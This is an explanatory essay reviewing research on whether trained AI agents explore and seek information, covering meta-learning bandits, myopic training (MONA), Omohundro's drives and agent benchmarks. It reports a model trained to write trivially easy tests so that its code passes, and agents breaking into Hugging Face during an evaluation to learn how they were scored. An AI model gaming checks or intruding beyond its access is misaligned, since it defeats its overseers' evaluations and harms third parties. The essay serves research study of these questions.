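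One test used a slot machine with ten arms and 100 pulls. The first arm always paid 0.5. The average payouts of the other nine came from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so each was usually worse than the first arm, but the best of the nine would typically pay about 1.5. A good policy is to use a few pulls to find that arm and then stay with it. Norman and Clune trained five agents with RL², an established meta-reinforcement learning method. Four learned to pull only the first arm and earned exactly 50. The five agents averaged 56.1, while Thompson sampling earned 123.3.

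When the researchers reduced the first arm's payout from 0.5 to 0, the RL² agents' earnings more than doubled, to 117.9.

Norman and Clune attribute this to the order in which an agent learns. At the start of training, the agent acts at random. If it happens to find an excellent arm, it doesn't reliably return to it, so it gains little from the discovery. Every pull of an unfamiliar arm also gives up the sure 0.5. Exploring therefore lowers the agent's total reward at this stage, and training teaches it not to explore. It then stops finding excellent arms, so it never learns to return to them. If the first arm gives no reward, unfamiliar arms are no worse on average, and the agent keeps trying them for long enough to learn to use what it finds.

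A second test used a grid of 81 squares containing eight hidden objects, with values spread evenly from −4 to 2. An unfamiliar object is worth −1 on average. One in three has a positive value, averaging 1, so an agent that reliably returns to the good ones gains an average of a third of a point per object found in each later episode. Over ten episodes, finding an object is worthwhile only if the agent goes back to good ones more than a third of the time. Otherwise, it does better to stay still. Agents trained with RL² or with VariBAD, the method of Zintgraf and colleagues, learned to hardly move. A third method, HyperX, adds a bonus for visiting new places and gradually reduces it to zero during training. Its agents also learned to stay mostly still as the bonus disappeared. In a more complicated maze, every agent trained with RL² or VariBAD learned to spin on the spot.

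Norman and Clune's method, First-Explore, trains two policies. The exploiting policy is trained to maximize reward in one episode, using what the exploring policy has found. The exploring policy gets no credit for the rewards it collects and is trained only to improve the next exploiting episode. After training, the researchers work out how many exploring episodes to run before exploiting. The combination earned 127.7 on the slot machine. On the grid it scored 2.0, compared with 0.2 for RL² and VariBAD, and in the maze it scored 0.47, where the best possible score is at most 0.64.

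These results qualify what Lange and Sprekeler found. Their trained networks failed to explore only when exploring would have gained them little, but most of the RL² agents missed out on more than half of the reward they could have obtained. The setups differ, however. Lange and Sprekeler's second arm was the only source of reward, so their networks never had to give up a good, certain reward to explore. Norman and Clune were also comparing established methods with their own, and other training methods might avoid the problem. Still, an agent can ignore useful knowledge even when its goal, lifetime and surroundings all favour exploring.

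First-Explore avoids this by making information part of what it trains for, so it doesn't show that a goal like earning money from slot machines leads to exploration by itself. Norman and Clune also warn that penalties don't deter the exploring policy, because it ignores its own rewards. A robot chef trained this way might endanger people while trying out a recipe. The exploring policy is also short-sighted. Each exploring episode aims only to help the next exploiting one, so the policy may miss experiments that would be useful only after further experiments.

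### Information before a single choice

A short-sighted agent can still have reason to learn, because it can often use information immediately. Good's theorem, for instance, applies even to an agent that cares only about the outcome of a single choice.

*The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) uses an example from economics in which an agent chooses from several boxes and keeps the contents of only one. One box is already open and contains 10. Box A contains 14 with probability 1/2 and box B contains 18 with probability 1/5; each is otherwise empty. Opening either box takes 1 from the agent's final total.

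The agent can open a box and still take the 10 afterwards, so opening boxes can be worthwhile even though, on its own, box A is worth only 7 − 1 = 6 on average and box B only 2.6. Opening A and then choosing gives 0.5 × 14 + 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 11 on average. The best policy is to open B first, and to open A if B is empty, which gives 11.4. After subtracting the cost of opening boxes, the agent therefore gets 1.4 more on average than if it took the 10 immediately, even though it makes only one final choice and receives only one prize.

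An agent that looks only one box ahead would open A first, because opening A and stopping gives 11 while opening B and stopping gives 10.6. It would average 11.3, which is nearly as good as the best policy. But Scully and Terenin note that in other versions of the problem, an agent that looks only one step ahead can fall arbitrarily far short of the best policy. So mild short-sightedness doesn't stop an agent from seeking information, but the agent may seek the wrong information.

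Whether the reply succeeds depends on the kind of short-sightedness. If opening the boxes and taking a prize all happen within one episode, an episode-myopic agent should open boxes as readily as a far-sighted one. The same is true of an agent whose whole task is to choose a box. But if opening a box is a separate step, it has an immediate reward of −1, while taking the prize in the open box has an immediate reward of 10, so a step-myopic agent will take the prize.

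A step-myopic agent can still use information it gets without taking a separate action, such as a map included with its instructions. It may not need much, since Richens and colleagues show in Theorem 2 that goals that depend only on the next action don't require an accurate world model. So for short-sighted agents, it is more plausible that some information would help nearly every goal than that nearly every agent will seek it out.

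### How short-sighted current training is

Norman and Clune describe standard reinforcement learning as maximising the expected reward of a single episode. Such training can teach an agent to spend the first hour of a task investigating if that makes the rest of the task go better. It does not reward learning that helps only with the next task, unless developers train on sequences of tasks, as in meta-reinforcement learning. How much this limits the argument depends on the length of an episode. A coding agent that answers one question per episode has little reason to study how a whole program works, but one that maintains the program for a week within a single episode has a strong reason to do so.

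Developers could choose a shorter horizon. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose this in *MONA* as a safety measure against reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward by doing something its designers didn't want. They are most concerned about multi-step hacks, because people may not recognise the plan behind them. In one experiment, a language model first wrote tests for a computer program and then wrote the program, earning reward if the program passed. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write trivially easy tests. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on better tests that the researchers had kept back.

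The method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, sets the discount factor to zero, so the model gets no credit for writing tests that its program later passes easily. To keep the agent useful, an overseer adds a reward for each action based on how helpful it seems likely to be in the long run. The overseer must judge this without seeing how things turned out, because otherwise the approval could reward a multi-step hack for its results. In the programming experiment, models trained this way earned less measured reward but wrote programs that did better on the withheld tests.

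The method changes why an agent would seek knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues define a step as ending when the agent receives a reward or a response from the environment that it could act on, so searching for a document and using what it says are separate steps. Training rewards the search only if the overseer approves of searching. The agent still has a reason of its own to learn about the overseer, because it can earn more approval on the current step if it knows what the overseer likes.

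Farquhar and colleagues present MONA as preparation for training much more capable systems. They don't recommend it for today's systems, because the risks it guards against are still limited and it stops agents from learning good strategies that people don't understand. If developers adopted it widely, premise 5 would be false of the training objective of many advanced systems. But those systems might still look ahead. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a language model trained to predict only the next token still writes coherent paragraphs. Far-sighted behavior under MONA would be the reverse of what happened with Norman and Clune's agents, which behaved short-sightedly despite having a far-sighted objective.

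Such an agent would investigate roughly as much as its overseer thought worthwhile. On the island, an overseer that is 90% sure the ore is in the northern valley will approve of digging there at once. Training would then favour digging, even if the machine had seen evidence that made it much less sure than the overseer.

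## Whether trained agents seek information

Training can reward an AI system either for investigating first or for starting the task immediately, so an ideal agent's behavior is only a rough guide to a trained agent's. The prediction that advanced systems will mostly investigate anyway depends on the idea that they will have a drive to do so.

Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007; in print 2008) that advanced AI systems will have certain drives "unless explicitly counteracted", including drives to model their own operation, improve themselves, protect themselves and their goals, and acquire resources and use them efficiently.

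*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro 2013) derives the search for knowledge from other drives. Its example is a chess robot whose only goal is to win as many games as possible against good players. The robot needs computing power, and money for chess books and tutors. The sooner it finds resources, the longer it can use them and the less likely others are to take them first, so it has what Omohundro calls an "exploration drive". It will also want information that other people hold, which it could get by trading, spying or breaking in. And it will look for better chess algorithms early, because it has to discover an improvement only once and can benefit from it from then on.

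This reasoning applies to an agent that maximises expected utility over a long period and cares only about chess. Omohundro expected self-improving systems to approach that ideal, but a trained system that can't redesign itself may be far from it.

His definition also makes a drive hard to disprove. If a trained agent doesn't investigate, someone can always reply that its training counteracted the drive, but then the claim predicts nothing. The word "explicitly" suggests that only deliberate measures count as counteracting a drive, such as a rule against opening certain files. On this stricter reading, an agent that fails to look merely because its training never rewarded looking has no drive to look.

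### Investigating without curiosity

A drive in Omohundro's sense doesn't require feeling. *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* separates three things people call curiosity: something humans enjoy for its own sake, an instinct evolution gave them, and behaviours that help with figuring out the world. An AI that has to learn about the world needs only the behaviours.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent* (2025), on their website If Anyone Builds It, that an agent can decide what to investigate by calculating the value of information, without taking pleasure in discovery. They consider the objection that a calculation would miss discoveries nobody could foresee. For example, a curious person might dig up an odd-looking patch of soil for no particular reason and find buried treasure.

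On one account, people learn which oddities are worth investigating from cases where investigating was useful, and an agent without curiosity could learn from the same cases. Suppose one in 200 discoloured patches of ground hides something worth 1,000 minutes of the agent's work. Digging up a patch is then worth five minutes on average, so the agent should dig if that takes three minutes but not if it takes ten. It doesn't need to know what a particular patch hides, only what digging up such patches has been worth on average.

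Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence is more likely to calculate whether information is worth seeking than to feel curious. Calculation suits any agent that doesn't value exploring for its own sake. An agent that calculates doesn't waste time on useless puzzles and can adjust quickly to new kinds of knowledge. Human curiosity is much older than science, which may be why the mathematics of lightning bores many students even though it is far more useful than stories about Thor. Even an AI that started out curious might replace its curiosity with calculation, since any agent with finite resources has reason to use them efficiently.

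The two ways of investigating can lead to very different behaviour in the long run. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that wants to eat the tastiest possible cheesecake. It might spend a million years and a whole galaxy's resources trying every plausible recipe, until it expected almost no improvement from further trials. It would then keep making the best recipe until the end of time. An agent that enjoyed discovery for its own sake would have a reason to keep trying new recipes.

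They call calculation the most likely outcome, not a certain one. Language models may end up with useful strategies mixed into their final goals, as humans did. If developers reward an AI early on for exploring at random, it might develop instincts and desires about information, though these probably wouldn't closely resemble human curiosity. Such an agent would seek information even when its original task gave it no reason to.

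A commenter on *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* thinks that powerful AI systems will have curiosity drives by default. The commenter agrees that a superintelligence could plan its way to curious behaviour, but argues that it must first become superintelligent, and that rewarding curiosity is a very effective way to help it learn. This is compatible with the post's title claim if a system begins with a curiosity drive and later replaces it with planning. But the commenter is predicting what developers will find useful, and developers have other options.

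Another commenter describes one of these. Robots that share everything they learn could each commit fanatically to a single theory of the world and act on it until they succeed or break. Their shared model would then learn from all the results. The population would explore very well even though no robot in it had any tendency to investigate. Reinforcement learning for language models works a little like this, since developers sample many attempts at a task and reinforce the better ones. Random variation between attempts can find good strategies during training without producing a model that looks for information when working alone.

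### Exploration when the task demands it

Software can turn a language model into an agent by carrying out the actions the model chooses and showing it the results. The first experiments on whether such agents explore used slot machines.

*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, which newer models have long since overtaken. In the main experiment, the models chose repeatedly among five arms, one of which paid out 60% of the time and the others 40%. They had no special training for the task, so they had to learn from the record of earlier pulls in their prompt. With the simplest prompt, GPT-4 played ten games of 100 pulls, and in five of them it never chose the best arm in the second half.

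This is about as bad as a greedy rule that tries each arm once and then always pulls the arm with the highest average so far. The greedy rule failed in the same way in 48% of games, while Thompson sampling failed in 1%. The best arm has a 40% chance of paying nothing on its only trial, and there is an 87% chance that at least one of the other four pays. If both happen, the best arm's average stays at zero while the average of the arm that paid stays above zero, so the greedy rule never returns to the best arm. This alone causes the failure in about 35% of games.

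The only combination of model and prompt that explored well was GPT-4 with a prompt that hinted at the need to explore, gave a running average for each arm, and told it to reason step by step. Over 40 games of 200 pulls each, this combination abandoned the best arm in only 3% of games. When a plain list of results replaced the averages, the figure rose to 12%. With some other prompts, GPT-4 kept pulling all the arms about equally often, so it went on gathering information without using it.

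Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, looked for the cause in Google's Gemma 2 models. On machines with ten arms, the two larger models tried an average of only 6.5 arms in 50 pulls, and hardly any new ones after the first ten pulls. The smallest model, with two billion parameters, tried four. It also tended to copy whichever action appeared most often in its record, even if that action earned little reward.

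The main problem was failing to act on knowledge. The researchers asked the largest model, which has 27 billion parameters, to write out a standard exploration method, do the calculations and act on the result. The method adds a bonus to each arm's average, with larger bonuses for arms the agent has tried less. The model identified the right arm in 87% of cases. In those cases, it pulled that arm only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pulled the best-looking arm among those it had already tried. An agent can apparently work out that it should investigate and still not do so, which is a problem for any prediction that infers an agent's behaviour directly from its intelligence.

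Schmied and colleagues then trained the two smaller models by reinforcement learning, mainly rewarding them for the payouts they received. The smallest model explored less at first and more later, and ended up trying 12 percentage points more of the arms than it had originally. Norman and Clune's agents may have been stuck in a similar early phase, having learned to avoid exploring before they could use what they found. Adding a bonus for trying new arms raised coverage further, from 50% to 70%. When the researchers made the largest untrained model try every arm at the start, it did almost as well as the standard method, so it could use information but didn't gather enough on its own.

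The training tasks in that experiment were all much alike, so the models might have learned a habit that works only on slot machines. In *Training a Generally Curious Agent*, Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested whether exploration carries over to other tasks. They designed ten groups of tasks in which an agent has to uncover hidden information, including twenty questions, Wordle, Battleship, customer service and a murder mystery. They had an eight-billion-parameter Llama model attempt each task many times and trained it to prefer attempts that succeeded in few turns. After about 22,500 attempts, its average success rate had risen by 47% of its original value.

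They also trained versions of the model on nine groups of tasks and tested them on the tenth. In one such test, the model had 20 pulls to find the best arm of a slot machine. Its success rate rose from 42.25% to 62.25%, although it had never trained on slot machines. The model hardly improved on Mastermind, where it had to guess a secret code.

This is good evidence that training can produce a skill more general than the training tasks. The skill is also close to what the argument about goals predicts. Tajwar and colleagues use the curiosity in their title to mean gathering only the information a task requires, rather than wishing to know everything. But all ten groups reward finding something out, as twenty questions does, so success on one after training on the other nine doesn't show what the model would do in a job where the need for information is less obvious.

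*Look Before You Leap* (Ye, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested exploration separately from task performance. The researchers placed agents in three text-based worlds (a household, a science laboratory and a crafting game), gave them no task, and told them to learn as much as they could in 100 steps. For each world, the researchers had listed the places, objects and possible actions that a good explorer should discover. They also gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, a summary of what each agent found and measured how much the summary helped with later tasks.

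| Explorer | Share of the list discovered | Change in the small model's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5% | +8.6 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% | +2.0 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.9% | −1.7 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.5% | −2.2 points |
| Qwen3-4B after reinforcement learning on tasks | 18.8% | −0.8 points |

Stronger models explored far more thoroughly when told to. Summaries from the weaker explorers made the small model perform worse, probably because the incomplete notes distracted it. Radner and Stiglitz made the related point that a little information can be worth nothing, though here it was harmful.

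Reinforcement learning made Qwen3-4B explore less, whereas it had made Schmied and colleagues' model explore more. This is probably because the training tasks differed in how much they varied. On the slot machines, the best arm changed from game to game, so finding it always increased the reward. An agent that trains repeatedly in similar households can learn where things usually are and go straight there. Ye and colleagues attribute the decline to the training objective, which rewards only finishing tasks. The two explanations are compatible, because an objective that rewards only results encourages exploration to the extent that the training tasks require it.

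The hardest current test of exploration is probably ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games without instructions that the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. A system has to experiment to find out what its moves do and what counts as winning, and its score also depends on how many moves it needs compared with people. People can solve all the games. The best AI systems scored below 1% when the test came out, but newer ones have since done much better.

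Together with Claude Opus 4.5's results in the study by Ye and colleagues, this suggests that earlier findings of poor exploration are weak evidence of what the best current systems *can* do. But in a game without instructions, a player has nothing to do except explore. An agent with a detailed assignment can usually start work at once, so results from such a game don't show whether it would explore first.

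### Exploration that nobody asked for

In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) took three existing tests of AI agents and put a complete solution to each task where the agents could find it. In Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line tasks, the solution was a file in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, where agents manage things like emails and calendars, it was a command whose documentation states that it "returns the complete solution to this task". The researchers then recorded how often agents saw the solution and how often they acted on it, such as by opening the file.

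On Terminal-Bench, the agents saw the file in about 80% of runs but used it in only 37% to 50%. On AppWorld, they saw the command's description in more than 90% of runs and used the command in fewer than 7%. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b saw the description in 97.5% of runs and ran the command in about one in 190.

By a rough calculation, gpt-oss-120b would have completed at least 97.5% of the AppWorld tasks if it had run the command whenever it saw the description and followed the answer. It completed 43.1%, compared with 40.5% when there was no solution to find. Running one command and following its answer would therefore have raised its success rate by more than 50 percentage points.

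Some agents may have left the solution alone because using it seemed like cheating. If that were the main reason, more reasoning would probably have made them more reluctant to use it. But on Terminal-Bench, raising gpt-oss-120b's reasoning effort from low to high increased how often it used the files it had seen, from 18% to 46%. On AppWorld, extra reasoning made almost no difference, so reluctance to cheat remains a possible explanation there.

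The agents' tools also mattered. On a test of software repairs, Engländer and colleagues gave some agents a dedicated file editor as well as the command line. Those agents completed more tasks but were less likely to examine a solution they had come across. This was true even of a model that had never used the editor during fine-tuning. The researchers suspect that agents with an editor start editing by habit, while those without one have to examine their surroundings first.

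Agents used the planted solutions most often when prompts told them to investigate every file they found. The same prompts also gave the best results on the ordinary Terminal-Bench, which had no planted solutions. So the agents' usual reluctance to investigate wasn't a sensible way to save effort. Even with the best combination of tools, reasoning and instructions, agents ignored the solution in most runs.

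The breadth of the training mattered too. Engländer and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of a model on AppWorld's own narrow range of tasks and another on the broader range in Terminal-Bench. On AppWorld with planted solutions, the copies compared as follows:

| | Trained on AppWorld tasks | Trained on Terminal-Bench tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the task in one attempt | 44.2% | 34.5% |
| Used the solution in one attempt | 3.7% | 6.3% |
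| Completed the task at least once in ten attempts | 65.8% | 69.0% |
| Used the solution at least once in ten attempts | 26.9% | 41.5% |

Narrow training produced an agent that was better at its routine and less likely to notice that the routine was unnecessary. This is the expected effect of a narrower task prior. The models in this study are weaker than the best available in October 2026, so newer systems may behave differently.

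Ye and colleagues found that developers can directly change how often agents seek information. They trained models on a mixture of ordinary tasks and exploration, with one attempt in six rewarded for how much of the world the agent discovered. In later tasks, these models looked for information when they got into difficulty more often than models trained on tasks alone, even though no one told them to explore. In failed attempts, the rate of information-seeking rose from 1.0% to 7.5%, and the rate of recovery from errors rose from 0% to 20.1%. For Qwen3-4B, the overall success rate rose from 73.9% to 77.2%, and to 79.5% if the model could explore before it received its task.

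*What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026) likewise attributes agents' ignorance of their surroundings more to weak incentives to explore than to difficulty retrieving what they have stored. Developers usually train agents to finish in as few steps as possible. The system described in *Clearing the Fog* (2026) learned to explore before acting by imitating examples from a stronger model, GPT-4o. The paper acknowledges that GPT-4o's knowledge may limit the exploration the weaker model learns.

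In all of these cases, smaller models explored little until someone rewarded or demonstrated exploration. On the stricter reading of Omohundro's definition, this is evidence against a drive in those models. The evidence about stronger systems is thinner. In August 2026, METR, which evaluates AI systems, examined a case in which OpenAI agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. It concluded that the agents seemed motivated primarily by understanding how the evaluation scored them.

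### Telling a drive from a habit

Those agents sought information nobody had asked them to get. This alone doesn't show a general drive to seek knowledge, because a habit from training could have the same effect. Almost every task in reinforcement learning has some way of scoring the agent, so training could teach an agent to find out how it is scored without teaching it to seek other kinds of knowledge.

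One way to distinguish the possible causes is to see what an agent does when information is useless or when the situation is unlike its training:

| Situation | Agent that calculates the value of information | Agent with a habit from training | Agent that wants information for its own sake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar task, useful fact, easy to find | Investigates | Investigates only if something resembles its training | Investigates |
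| Familiar task, but the usual search can't change the decision | Skips the search | Searches as usual | Searches only if the result would be new to it |
| New fact with no bearing on its goal | Ignores it | Ignores it unless it resembles its training | Investigates |

Behaviour like that in the first column, if an agent showed it across many different goals, would support instrumental convergence. The behaviour in the last column would instead show that information had become a final goal.

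An experiment could also test for calculation more precisely by varying how much information is worth. On the island, where a wrong dig wastes four days and the climb takes half a day, an agent that calculates should climb only if it is less than 87.5% sure where the ore is. If the climb takes a full day, the threshold should fall to 75%. An agent that climbs out of habit would be unlikely to match these thresholds. Researchers would also need to repeat the experiment with other goals and surroundings, since training on islands and valleys could teach an agent this particular calculation.

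Existing studies have done only parts of this. Tajwar and colleagues changed the tasks and found a skill that carried over to slot machines but hardly to Mastermind. Engländer and colleagues made information extremely valuable and very easy to get, and most agents still ignored it. The effect of extra reasoning on Terminal-Bench looks more like calculation, while the effect of the editor looks more like habit, so an agent may well have some of both.

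A stricter definition of curiosity wouldn't settle whether trained agents seek information. In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) argue that current language-model agents explore through random variation, not curiosity. In their view, a curious agent must predict how its surroundings will respond to its actions, improve those predictions as it goes, and choose actions because it expects them to improve the predictions. It must also retain what it learns beyond its current working memory. In the fullest version of curiosity, the agent decides for itself what to investigate.

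By this standard, an agent that perfectly calculates the value of information might not be curious, because it seeks better predictions only when they help with its goal. But the argument for instrumental convergence describes this kind of agent.

Researchers would also need to know what the training rewarded. If an agent that was penalized for taking extra steps doesn't seek information, they could train a second copy without the penalty. If the second copy does seek information, the penalty was suppressing the tendency. If it doesn't, and nothing else in its training discouraged seeking information, there was probably no tendency to suppress.

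Similar comparisons could help explain why an agent looks for information about how people score it. Researchers could give it an ordinary job in which the score has no effect on its goal, and leave two files within reach, one about how they score the job and one with facts the job requires. An agent that works out which information serves its goal would read the facts and ignore the scoring file, while an agent that picked up a habit of checking the scoring in training might open that file first.
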